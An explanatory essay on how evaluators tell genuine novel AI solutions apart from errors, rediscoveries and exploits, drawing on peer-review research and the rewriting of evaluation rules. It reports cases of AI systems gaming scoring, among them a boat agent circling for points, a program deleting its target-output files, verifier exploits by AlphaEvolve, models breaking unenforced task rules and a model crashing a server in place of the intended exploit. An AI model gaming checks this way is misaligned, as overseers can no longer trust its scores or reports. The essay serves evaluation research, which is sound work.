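# Telling genuine novel solutions apart from errors and exploits when overseeing AI

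## What has to be told apart, and the two ways to be wrong

AI systems write software, look for mathematical constructions and design physical objects, and somebody has to judge the results. Most results look roughly like what the evaluator had in mind, but occasionally a program is far shorter than anyone thought possible, or a design beats the published record by a factor of two. Such a result may be a real discovery, a mistake, a method published long ago, or a trick that earns the score without doing the work. The difference matters to anyone who trains AI systems, measures them or relies on what they find.

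The evaluator usually has more evidence than the result alone. Many tasks come with a *verifier*, the program or procedure that automatically decides whether a submission passes. For software, this is typically a set of tests. The task's author often has a *reference solution* in mind, the answer they would have given. There may also be a *transcript*, the step-by-step record of what the AI system wrote, ran and read during the task. Because transcripts are long, evaluators sometimes give them to a *model judge*, a language model that classifies the submission.

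### Five kinds of unexpected result

A *genuine novel solution* is a valid result that does the intended task in a way the evaluator did not expect and nobody had found before. For example, Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes an amateur who prompted ChatGPT to solve a question about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no member divides another evenly. Specialists had looked at the question before, and the mathematician Terence Tao thinks they had all made "a slight wrong turn at move one".

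A *rediscovery* is also correct, but it is already in the literature. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. The search used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and a verifier scores each version. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction matched a published one outside a three-dimensional subspace, up to trivial changes of variable, although nobody had explicitly given the system the paper containing it. The construction may still improve one of the smaller terms in the bound, so a single result can be mostly rediscovery and slightly new.

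An *error* is a mistake that doesn't take advantage of the scoring. In March 2016, in the fourth game of a five-game Go match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79. It estimated its chance of winning at around 70 percent at that point, and the estimate dropped sharply only at move 87, according to WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016).

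An *exploit*, also called "reward hacking" or "specification gaming", scores well by using a gap in the scoring or the rules instead of doing the task. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an example from GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs by mutating them and breeding from the mutants that pass the most tests. Researchers gave it a buggy sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because the tests did not count an empty list as out of order.

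An *off-target solution* is correct for the task as written but misses what the task's author meant. Lehman and colleagues also describe an evolved optical system that met the formal specification and outperformed earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

An exploit differs only slightly from an off-target solution. The sorting program passed its tests but did not sort, so it failed the task under any interpretation. The optical system met its specification, but the specification was flawed.

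Neither label depends on what the AI system was "trying" to do. NIST, the US standards agency, took this position in late 2025 when it discussed models that cheat on evaluations. It wrote that the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model understood that it was breaking an unstated expectation. Evaluators therefore don't have to work out what the model understood or was trying to do, but their judgment relies heavily on an intent they may never have written down.

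### False rejection and false acceptance

For most purposes the five kinds reduce to valid and not valid, and an evaluator can be wrong about either.

| | The evaluator accepts it | The evaluator rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid solution, however unusual | Correct | False rejection |
| Error, exploit or off-target solution | False acceptance | Correct |

The top row holds every *unconventional valid solution*, meaning any valid result reached by an unexpected route, whether or not it is new to the world. A rediscovery belongs there because it does the task. Crediting it as new is a separate mistake, which matters only when somebody claims a discovery.

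*Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a likely false rejection. In one scenario of the τ²-bench benchmark, the model plays an airline's service agent, and a customer wants to change the flights on a basic economy booking. The airline does not allow flight changes in basic economy, so the benchmark counted a refusal as the correct response. But the airline's policy lets basic economy passengers change cabin, and it allows flight changes in other cabins. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed upgrading the cabin first and then changing the flights. The benchmark scored this as a failure, though Anthropic called the solution insightful and legitimate.

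Anthropic called this behaviour "loophole exploitation" in its system card for the same model, which reports the model's safety tests. *Claude Opus 4.5*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the passage, in which Anthropic adds that the behaviour went away once the policy stated that no path to a modification was acceptable. So one company gave the same behaviour two opposite labels, and both are defensible. The benchmark was right if the airline meant that these passengers should never get their flights changed, but it made a false rejection if the airline meant only what its policy said.

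False acceptance can also happen when the evaluator is human. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand trained with human feedback to grasp an object. The hand hovered between the camera and the object, and the evaluator mistook this for a grasp.

With a fixed amount of information, an evaluator can trade one kind of mistake for the other but cannot eliminate both. An evaluator who rejects everything strange will never credit a strange exploit, but will also reject every unconventional valid solution. The number of each kind of mistake depends on the *base rate*, the share of all submissions that belong to a given class. This share can be high for exploits. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites one set of software tasks on which a model attempted exploits in about 80 percent of its runs.

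### Why surprise does not sort them

Lehman and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that the strangeness of a result indicates its class. They asked fellow researchers in digital evolution, where a program copies, varies and selects candidate designs in a computer, for stories of results that had surprised them, and selected 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. They define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations and stress that it is a feature of the experimenter's *subjective experience*, so how surprising a result seems depends partly on the experimenter.

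The anecdotes fell into four groups. In the first, the scoring rule did not capture what the researcher wanted. In the second, the search found a bug in the simulator or the hardware. The third group held legitimate solutions that went beyond what the researchers had thought possible, and the fourth held designs that resembled ones in nature. The editors picked their favourite stories, so the size of each group is weak evidence of how often such things happen. They still thought the most common source of surprise was probably the gap between what researchers mean to select and what they actually select.

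The same process produces all four groups. A generator proposes variants of the current candidates, the verifier scores each one, and the high scorers become the parents of the next round. The score is the only information about a candidate that the search receives. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives a toy example in which a program proposes the centres of circles and a checker returns a radius. AlphaEvolve rewrites the program to increase that radius, and the loop isn't specific to geometry. The search moves towards whatever raises the number, whether that is a better arrangement or a flaw in the checker, and Lehman and colleagues observe that a loophole is often simpler to reach.

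Exploits and genuine new solutions both tend to be surprising, because a search mostly finds what nobody thought of. Evaluators who had foreseen a gap in the scoring would have closed it, and they would hardly have needed the search to find a better method they already had in mind.

AlphaEvolve has produced both improved solutions and exploits in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that by late May 2025 the team had tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution in 23, matched earlier work in 36 and fell short on the rest. In the same experiments, Georgiev and colleagues saw a "cheating phenomenon". Some verifiers, for instance, used a discrete approximation of a condition that should hold everywhere, such as positivity, and the system exploited the difference. Tao, a co-author of the paper, wrote in *math discovery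 at scale* that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the team's verification code.

Two of the stories that Lehman and colleagues collected show how alike an exploit and a genuine solution can look. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. He correctly suspected a problem with the simulator. The software applied a force so large that the number overflowed to zero, which the simulator scored as a very gentle landing. Babak Hodjat tested a different system on the problem of learning to forward a selected input signal, and it returned solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters again suspected an exploit, so they ran the solution on every possible case, expecting to expose a bug in the scoring, but it passed them all. It needed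 fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated them.

Feldt and Hodjat had the same grounds for suspicion. Their results were too good, and had either come too easily or were too small. Only a further check distinguished the overflow from the valid solution.

Some solutions are hard to classify even after they have been checked. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that told two frequencies apart perfectly, but only on the chip he had used and at the laboratory's temperature. Lehman and colleagues count it among the legitimate surprises, but a manufacturer who wanted to copy the design onto thousands of chips would presumably call it off-target.

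### The racing boat and move 37

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but it earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down. They place this behaviour at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions and a move by AlphaGo at the other. The correctness of the specification changes along the spectrum, while the ingenuity of the search stays the same. They add that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them."

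In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe the best-known exploit in this literature. They trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which players are supposed to finish the race quickly but earn points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

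When AlphaGo played move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake, as Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond*. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. First impressions would have misled an evaluator here and also in the case of the boat, which looked like a superhuman racer when judged only by its score.

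A move's rarity does not help much either. Google put the chance that a human would play move 37 at 1 in 10,000, and gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the move that drew AlphaGo into its error. Yet *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond, a professional player, was convinced after reviewing the game that move 78 did not work. In the fifth game, an early move by AlphaGo seemed to be a blunder, though Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) left open that it was a strong new idea. AlphaGo won that game, but the win does not settle whether the move was good, because a player can win despite a bad move.

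The boat differs from move 37 in how the score relates to the purpose. Winning is the purpose in Go, so a strange move is either good or an error, whereas the points in CoastRunners were only a stand-in for the race. But when the opponent is software, even a player that wins can fail to serve the game's purpose. In a 1997 student tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, one evolved player began requesting moves extremely far away. Its opponents' programs expanded their boards to fit, ran out of memory and forfeited.

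This suggests that Krakovna and colleagues are a little too pessimistic. Anyone who knows the boat is supposed to race can see within a minute of watching that it isn't. Their claim holds better when nobody decided in advance what was intended, as with the airline's customer.

### What the judgement is for

How much each mistake costs depends on what happens after the verdict, and there are three common uses.

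One use of the verdict is as a training reward, where it changes the system because training strengthens whatever scored well. A false acceptance therefore makes the next exploit more likely, which Rogero calls almost tautologically true. Rogero also reports Anthropic's finding that models which learned to reward hack showed more deception and sabotage elsewhere. In one of the program-repair experiments in Lehman and colleagues' collection, a single candidate deleted the files that held the target outputs, and from then on it and all its peers received perfect marks. False rejection does less obvious harm in training, by steering the system back towards the reference solution and away from valid methods that the task's author had not considered.

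When the verdict goes into a benchmark score, it affects how people compare models. False acceptance inflates the score, so it no longer predicts how the model will do on real work. NIST adds that this makes comparisons unfair, since it effectively penalises models that follow the intent of the instructions. False rejection lowers the score, most of all for whichever model finds the most unusual valid solutions.

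The remaining use is accepting a discovery. A false acceptance leads other people to build on a wrong result, and a false rejection may bury something that nobody finds again for years. This is also the only use in which rediscovery matters much. Even with human work, good experts can come close to a false rejection. According to Quanta Magazine, Terence Tao commented on a mathematics site that he had found a flaw in an argument that a contributor named van Doorn had worked out without AI. Van Doorn defended the argument, and after a rapid exchange Tao agreed that it was correct.

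## What peer review research shows about judging unconventional work

Research on peer review gives some idea of how often skilled people make false rejections and false acceptances. In peer review, experts read grant proposals and manuscripts from others in their field and advise a funder or journal editor on what to accept. Researchers have compared how reviewers treat ordinary and unusual work, and have sent reviewers papers with deliberate mistakes to see how many they catch. Most of the evidence on false rejection is indirect, because nobody knows how well a rejected idea would have turned out.

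### Medical proposals and the novelty penalty

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at a US medical school. The school asked for research ideas on endocrine-related disease and received 150 proposals, each about six pages long and written by one person. Each of the 142 evaluators, all accomplished researchers at the school, rated each proposal in a randomly assigned block of 15 for likely impact, from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 ratings. They did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

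To measure novelty without relying on anyone's opinion, the team had a professional librarian label each proposal with terms from Medical Subject Headings, the standard vocabulary for indexing medical papers. A typical proposal had 12 terms, which form 66 pairs. For each pair, the researchers checked whether any of the roughly 21 million papers in PubMed was indexed under both terms. A proposal's novelty was the share of its pairs that appeared in no earlier paper, converted to a percentile.

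Evaluators gave the most novel proposals lower scores. After adjustments, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel (standard error 0.64), a gap of about one standard deviation of the scores. Most of the drop was among the most novel fifth of proposals, and among the least novel, a little more novelty raised the score. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), the working paper that preceded the article, estimated that one standard deviation of extra novelty lowered a proposal by about seven places in the ranking of 150.

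The evidence for this penalty is weaker than it looks. An experimenter can randomise who reads a proposal but not how novel it is, so the team had to adjust for factors such as the topic, the author's publication record and the number of figures. They had these details for only 689 of the 2,130 pairs, which, at about 14 evaluators per proposal, cover only about 50 proposals. That is few for so many adjustments. Without any adjustments, the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points (standard error 0.20), which is indistinguishable from zero. Boudreau and colleagues point out that the penalty generally grew as they added controls, and take this as evidence that no hidden factor is producing it. That is a reasonable argument, but it also means that the result depends on the adjustments.

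The finding about specialists is much firmer because it does rest on random assignment. Evaluators who had never published on endocrine-related disease scored proposals 0.37 points higher than those who had. The team also compared the keywords of each evaluator's own papers with those of the proposal, and evaluators with the weakest match scored proposals about one point higher than those with the strongest. When the researchers ranked the proposals by the closest expert's score alone, the average proposal moved by about 32 places. Two unrelated rankings of 150 items would differ by about 50 places on average, so the choice of evaluator mattered a great deal, though some of the movement is noise from relying on one person.

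Why would specialists be harsher, and why would everyone be harsher on novel work? The team tested three explanations:

- **Noise.** Evaluators who know less about a proposal might simply make larger random mistakes. Their scores would then be more spread out, with the same average. In fact the averages moved and the spread did not.
- **Self-interest.** Evaluators might protect their own ideas from competitors or promote their own field. One would then expect an unusually strong reaction to proposals very close to their own work, particularly novel ones. The team found no such jump, and senior and junior evaluators behaved alike.
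- **Limited judgement.** Experts notice more details than outsiders do, and the extra details they notice may mostly be flaws. With very novel ideas, everyone has to extrapolate from what they already know, and they may misread the idea as a result.

Boudreau and colleagues favour the last explanation, mostly because the other two fail. But it could also have fit the opposite result. If specialists had been more generous, one could have said that they notice more merits. The team also concedes that very novel proposals may be worse on average, in which case the penalty would reflect good judgement rather than false rejection.

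### Concrete risks against vague benefits

In a different experiment, reported in *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) recruited 605 people with experience of reviewing grants in the style of the US National Institutes of Health. Each read two summaries of invented proposals, like those a colleague might present to a panel. One summary had no weaknesses. The other had a risk in the scientific approach, an inexperienced lead investigator, or both, but described the work's innovation in the same way.

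Reviewers usually gave the riskier proposal a worse overall score. This was true of 65 percent of reviewers when it had a weak investigator, 79 percent when it had a risky approach, and 88 percent when it had both. Good features also counted for less once a risk was present. Reviewers' innovation ratings strongly predicted the overall score for the flawless proposal, but much less strongly for the risky ones.

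Gallo and Schmaling suspect that the information reviewers were given partly explains this. The summary contained a specific way the project could fail, since serious toxicity in the first stage would rule out the later stages, but only a general statement that the work had high potential. Unconventional work often has this problem, because a critic can name something specific that might go wrong while an advocate can only say that the work might be important.

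Fewer than 8 percent of the people invited completed the experiment, and participants read 300 to 400 words instead of a whole proposal. The experiment also varied risk and kept novelty fixed, so it can't show that reviewers dislike novelty itself.

### Finished papers at 49 journals

The result was the opposite for finished papers. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) analysed 27,323 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals Cell and Cell Reports and to 47 physical science journals. The journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, a substantial advantage given the average acceptance rate of 32 percent.

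They measured novelty from the list of references. For each pair of journals that a manuscript cited, they counted how often papers published that year cited both. They compared this count with a simulation that shuffled the citations at random while keeping each journal's totals the same:

z = (observed count − average simulated count) / standard deviation of the simulated counts

A low z means that few people combine these two journals. Each manuscript has many such pairs and therefore a distribution of z values. The team measured novelty by the 10th percentile of this distribution, where a lower value means a more novel manuscript, and conventionality by the median. A manuscript can therefore be both novel and conventional if most of its combinations are familiar and a few are very unusual.

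Conventionality had an even larger effect. The acceptance rate was 19.9 percentage points higher for the most conventional fifth of manuscripts than for the least conventional fifth, though Cell showed the opposite pattern. Manuscripts that combined a familiar core with some unusual elements generally did best.

Editors gave novel manuscripts most of their advantage. When deciding which manuscripts to send to reviewers, they sent out the most novel fifth 5.6 points more often. Reviewers were roughly neutral, except in the physical science journals, where they slightly favoured novel work. In the final decision, editors again preferred novel manuscripts to others that reviewers had been equally enthusiastic about, by 7.0 points overall and by 18.1 points at Cell.

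The main weakness is missing data. The team generally needed a published reference list to calculate novelty, so it lost many rejected manuscripts that were never published or that it could not trace. About half of Cell's rejected submissions are missing, and the physical science data shrank from 44,350 manuscripts to 6,785. If novel papers are more likely to disappear after rejection, the surviving data will overstate how open journals are to novelty. Novelty at submission still predicted acceptance in a subset of Cell submissions for which Teplitskiy and colleagues had the original files. This eases the concern for Cell but provides little evidence about the other journals.

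### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference is that one group of evaluators read proposals and the other read finished work. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which this alone is enough to reverse the result. In the model, scientists value findings that change their minds, which must be findings they initially consider unlikely. A proposal has no results to overcome this doubt, so an unbiased reviewer will mark it down. If a finished paper has convincing results, the same reviewer will value it because it was surprising.

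The two studies also measured novelty differently. Boudreau's team used the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had no precedent, so a proposal with a very high score contained little that was familiar. Teplitskiy's team measured a manuscript's strangest combinations and its typical ones separately. The most novel proposals in the first study may therefore resemble the manuscripts with low conventionality in the second, which journals rejected more often. If so, the findings are partly consistent, and evaluators accept strange elements more readily when they can connect them to something they know.

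Another difference is that a journal editor can overrule the reviewers. In the grant competition, the prizes went to the proposals with the highest average scores, and nobody could overrule the average. *Does peer review identify the best papers*, a simulation of the publication process, finds that an active editor who does not simply count the reviewers' votes can mitigate some of peer review's failures. Editors have a lot of power at the most selective journals. According to the University of Vermont, a recent analysis of more than 110,000 submissions found that editors rejected about 80 percent of those to Science and over 70 percent of those to Science Advances before any outside reviewer saw them.

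But editors can't be the whole explanation, because the journals' reviewers did not penalise novelty either. The stage of the work and its connection to familiar literature seem to matter more. No experiment has yet changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) summarises an analysis by Liang and colleagues of about 700,000 publications, in which more novel papers took longer to get through review. The delay is a disadvantage even for papers that are eventually accepted, but it may also just mean that reviewers take more time to check unfamiliar work, as they should.

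### What the novelty measures leave out

Neither measure depends on a paper's argument. A proof that uses a standard tool in an unexpected way would probably count as ordinary because its keywords and references would be ordinary, while a nonsensical paper that cited an odd mixture of journals would count as novel. The measures are useful for finding patterns across thousands of papers, but they are of very little help in evaluating a particular one.

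People also use the word "novelty" loosely. *How should novelty be valued in science?*, an eLife essay, notes that it can mean anything from showing a well-known phenomenon in a new system to testing a hypothesis nobody has proposed. Reviewers' ratings can depend on superficial signs. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025), papers that cited more recent work received higher ratings for empirical novelty, but their technical novelty ratings differed little. Somebody who solves a problem with a forgotten, decades-old method might score badly on such a rating.

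Newer tools use language models to compare the content of papers directly. *NoveltyScope* (2026) describes a system that retrieves related papers, compares their tasks and contributions with those of the target paper, and assigns one of five novelty levels. Its developers had little time and computing power to test how much its design of four separate scoring roles helps.

Checking claims of novelty against the literature also has a more basic problem. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, finds that evidence supports the judgement "novel" more easily than "not novel". A search that finds nothing similar counts in favour of novelty, but a reviewer who denies novelty has to produce a specific earlier paper. This holds for both human and AI reviewers. One AI reviewer called the contribution novel in 83 percent of its claims about novelty, compared with 62 percent for human reviewers,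 yet the retrieved papers supported its claims better than the humans' claims. A reviewer can therefore score well on this kind of check while habitually agreeing with authors.

### Rejected papers that others went on to cite

Researchers can look for false rejections by tracking what happens to rejected papers. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014) reports a study by Kyle Siler and colleagues of 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals accepted 62 of them, and 757 of the rejected ones later appeared elsewhere. The accepted papers received more citations on average, but the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without peer review.

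This result suggests that the journals were not especially good at recognizing the very best papers, but it is weak evidence that they were biased against such papers. They accepted so few that if they had picked their 62 papers at random from the 819 that eventually appeared in print, they would have missed all 14 of the most cited about one time in three. A medical journal may also reject an excellent paper because it is too technical for its readers.

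In other studies, editors seem to do better. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (Paine and Fox, 2018) used questionnaires to study ecology manuscripts and found that editors were less than half as likely to reject an eventual high-impact paper as an ordinary one. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* (Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2011) found that papers published in one medical journal had a relative citation rate of 1.6, compared with 1.1 for those published elsewhere. The decision itself may cause part of such a gap, since more people read a paper in a prominent journal and can cite it.

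Citation counts may also be biased against novel work. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that novel papers took longer to gain recognition and were less likely to be among the top cited over a short period. Their citation counts also varied more than other papers'. The extra recognition came from other fields, while researchers in a paper's own field cited it no more than usual. Nesvisky's digest of the paper reports the researchers' conclusion that reviewers from a single discipline may miss some of the value of such work.

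Wang and colleagues also found that novel papers tend to end up in less prominent journals than expected. This is hard to reconcile with the preference for novelty at Cell, but they could not see which journals had rejected which papers. Perhaps researchers submit novel papers to the most prominent journals less often. The evidence on delay isn't entirely consistent either. In Teplitskiy and colleagues' data, novel papers received more citations in the first year. Over five years, the relationship between novelty and citations was negative and depended on which other factors the team controlled for.

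### Errors that reviewers miss

Evidence on false acceptance is more direct, because researchers can put known errors into a paper. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three test papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. Each paper contained nine major and five minor methodological errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

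Adding more reviewers helps less than one might expect, because some errors are much easier to spot than others and reviewers tend to find the same ones. If each reviewer independently had the same 29 percent chance of finding each error, three together would find about 64 percent of the errors, but three actual reviewers will usually find fewer.

Training does not help much either. Schroter and colleagues gave some of the reviewers face-to-face training and others a package to study alone, and both had only small effects. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve peer reviewers' ability to detect errors.

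Reviewers who missed more errors were less likely to recommend rejecting the paper. Over 60 percent of those who recommended rejection had noticed that the allocation of patients to treatments was biased, compared with fewer than 40 percent of the others. Many of the lenient verdicts therefore probably came from reviewers who had not seen the problem, and only some from reviewers who had seen it and considered it tolerable.

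In two experiments from 1998, reviewers missed errors that had been deliberately put into papers. Baxt and colleagues gave reviewers a fictitious manuscript with such errors, and 68 percent did not realise that its results did not support its conclusions, according to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*. *The Peer Review Process* describes an experiment in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and no reviewer found more than five. The same paper also describes SCIgen, a program that students wrote to generate nonsense papers, some of which passed peer review.

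### The same paper judged twice

Another approach is to have different people judge the same paper independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes how the programme chairs of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, tried this in 2014 with 170 of their 1,678 submissions. They randomly divided the reviewers into two committees, and both committees judged all 170 papers. The second committee rejected 49.5 percent of the papers that the first had accepted.

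The conference repeated the experiment in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports that one committee rejected 50.6 percent of the papers the other accepted. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have given about 78 percent, so the committees did considerably better than chance. But on 24 papers the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous, so discussion within a committee would not have revealed any doubt about these papers.

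These figures give a rough lower bound on the error rate. Out of 100 submissions, each committee accepts about 22, and the other committee rejects about 11 of those, so they disagree on about 22 papers. If each paper has one correct verdict, one committee is wrong on each of those 22, so at least 11 percent of the 200 verdicts are mistaken. The true figure could be much higher, since both committees can make the same mistake. But a conference has limited space, and a paper near the borderline may have no correct verdict.

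Peters and Ceci ran an earlier version of this test, published in 1982. They resubmitted published papers to the same journals under the names of less prestigious authors. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed that the work had already appeared, according to *Publishing Without Journals* (2026). Nine papers went on to full review, and the journals rejected eight of them, mostly for serious methodological flaws. These rejections reversed the journals' earlier verdicts, but the change of names may have contributed, so the result does not separate inconsistency from a preference for prestigious authors.

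### From peer review to AI outputs

An AI system usually delivers finished work, such as a running program or a readable proof. Its evaluator is therefore more like a paper reviewer than a grant panel, and the evidence can overcome initial doubts. An evaluator who sees only a plan or a short summary loses this advantage. Reviewers in that position gave a lot of weight to any specific risk they heard about, and people who oversee an AI agent's plans may well do the same.

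The findings about familiar context probably carry over too. An unexpected solution should be easier to judge if it comes with an explanation of which parts are standard and which are new. This helps a reader check the work, but it could also make a bad solution seem credible, and the journal data can't distinguish these effects.

The biggest difference between peer review and AI oversight is how heavily the work is optimised to pass evaluation. Authors may revise a paper for its reviewers and try several journals, but they rarely submit thousands of versions to the same reviewer and keep whichever scores best. An evolutionary search does this with its verifier, and training does something similar.

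Suppose an evaluator catches 95 percent of flawed submissions. A single flawed paper has a 5 percent chance of getting through, but a search that tries 100 different flawed candidates has a more than 99 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through, if the evaluator's misses are independent. If the evaluator always misses one particular kind of flaw, the search only has to find that kind once, and selection will then spread it. The experiments with planted errors don't test this kind of search, because the researchers chose the errors in advance and did not adapt them to what each reviewer missed. The results therefore probably make human review look better than it would be against an optimised exploit.

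The pressure is weaker when a person reviews only the final result and their verdict is not fed back into the search. But any result they see has already passed the verifier, so any remaining flaws are ones the verifier could not detect.

Evaluating AI outputs is in some ways easier than reviewing for a journal. Journal reviewers mostly read, whereas an evaluator can often run a program on new inputs or have a computer check a proof. The low detection rates at the BMJ came from people reading a paper, so they are little evidence of how well these other checks work.

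A correct verdict also means something different in peer review. Most studies that follow rejected papers use citations to judge which were good, but citations are a poor measure of truth. A useful method can attract many citations without being a major discovery, and people also cite papers to criticise them. Journals and conferences reject plenty of valid work because they have limited space or it would not interest their readers. Their rejection rates therefore don't measure how often reviewers mistake valid work for invalid work, which is what a false rejection means for a program or a proof. In mathematics and software, researchers can often establish whether a solution is valid, so they can measure these mistakes directly.

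Equally skilled reviewers can get very different results in different settings. Bornmann and Daniel (2010), in *The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication*, argue that the usefulness of peer review depends on its accuracy, the share of submissions that deserve acceptance, and the share that the journal accepts. At the chemistry journal they studied, 78 percent of acceptances were correct by their citation-based standard.

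If an evaluator accepts 80 percent of valid submissions and 20 percent of invalid ones, and 70 percent of submissions are valid, about 90 percent of the accepted ones will be valid. If only 20 percent of submissions are valid, this falls to 50 percent. The second case is plausible for AI systems, since one model attempted exploits in about 80 percent of its runs on some software tasks. Extra suspicion of strange results might therefore be reasonable when overseeing AI, even if it would be an unfair bias at a journal.

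## Stating the task so that an unexpected solution can be judged

Evaluators can settle some disputes over unexpected results before the AI system starts work by writing down what would count as a solution. Whether Claude Opus 4.5 helped the airline's customer legitimately depends on what the airline wanted, which the policy did not specify. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that the model found a second way to help. The policy prohibited "modifying" a basic economy booking, so the model cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted.

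Anthropic then wrote a corrected version of the airline tasks that fixed these loopholes and several other faults. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.1 and 70 percent on the original version, and 87.8 and 77.4 percent on the corrected one. The loopholes can't account for the whole change, because Anthropic fixed the other faults at the same time, but the faulty tasks had hidden a ten-point difference between the two models. Mathematicians have a similar problem when a published question leaves out a condition, as some in lists of Paul Erdős's problems do, and somebody solves it as printed.

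### What to write down

The following procedure covers most of the cases in this section:

1. State the goal and what the result is for. A maximum thickness would have ruled out the 20-metre lens.
2. List the permitted means, including tools, files and outside information.
3. List the forbidden means, and say what happens to a submission that uses them.
4. Delete every rule that nobody is going to enforce.
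5. Ask somebody to look for valid solutions that the wording or the tests would exclude, and fix whatever they find.

Stating the task first is important because once evaluators have seen a result, they can easily find a reading of the task that supports the verdict they already prefer.

The fourth step matters because an unenforced rule handicaps only the models that obey it and makes violations hard to interpret. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by the independent AI evaluator METR, mentions a task that restricts the model to a small set of programming operations. Models often used forbidden ones, and often got very high scores because the scoring program did not reliably catch this. METR could not tell whether the models were breaking the rule to score better or had forgotten it, so it left the task out of its count of exploits.

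How much a missing rule matters also depends on how the evaluator defines an exploit. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly prohibit. An evaluator can't apply this definition without a written scope. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US government's testing centre, instead ask whether the model exploited a gap between what a task should measure and how it works in practice. Their definition still applies when no rule covers the case, but then people have to argue about what the task was meant to measure.

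### How CAISI rewrote its rules

That testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, published in late 2025, describes mistakes in the centre's own instructions and how the centre corrected them.

The clearest case is CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can attack a server through a specific known vulnerability, or CVE. The scoring program checks only whether the model caused a specified effect, such as creating a file or making the server unresponsive. In one example from CAISI, GPT-4o ignored the vulnerability and sent the server random data until it stopped responding. Hamin and Edelman report that models succeeded without using the vulnerability in at least 4.8 percent of CAISI's logs for this benchmark.

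CAISI had never told the models that they had to use the vulnerability. It added a rule requiring them to, and warned that causing the effect any other way would count as a failure.

Another part of the same prompt was too broad. CAISI had told models to use only the information, files and machines it provided, and not to look up further details of the vulnerability. Read literally, this prohibited downloading the target software's source code, which human vulnerability researchers often do and CAISI considered reasonable. The new rule allows models to download and inspect the source code but still prohibits looking up analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it.

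The prompt lacked one rule, which led to false acceptances, and included another that was too broad, which risked wrongly rejecting models that worked as a human expert would. Making the whole prompt stricter or more lenient would have reduced one problem and worsened the other.

The new prompts also reduced false alarms when CAISI used AI models to review transcripts, though CAISI does not say by how much. This is probably because a reviewer that applies an overly broad rule literally will flag legitimate work.

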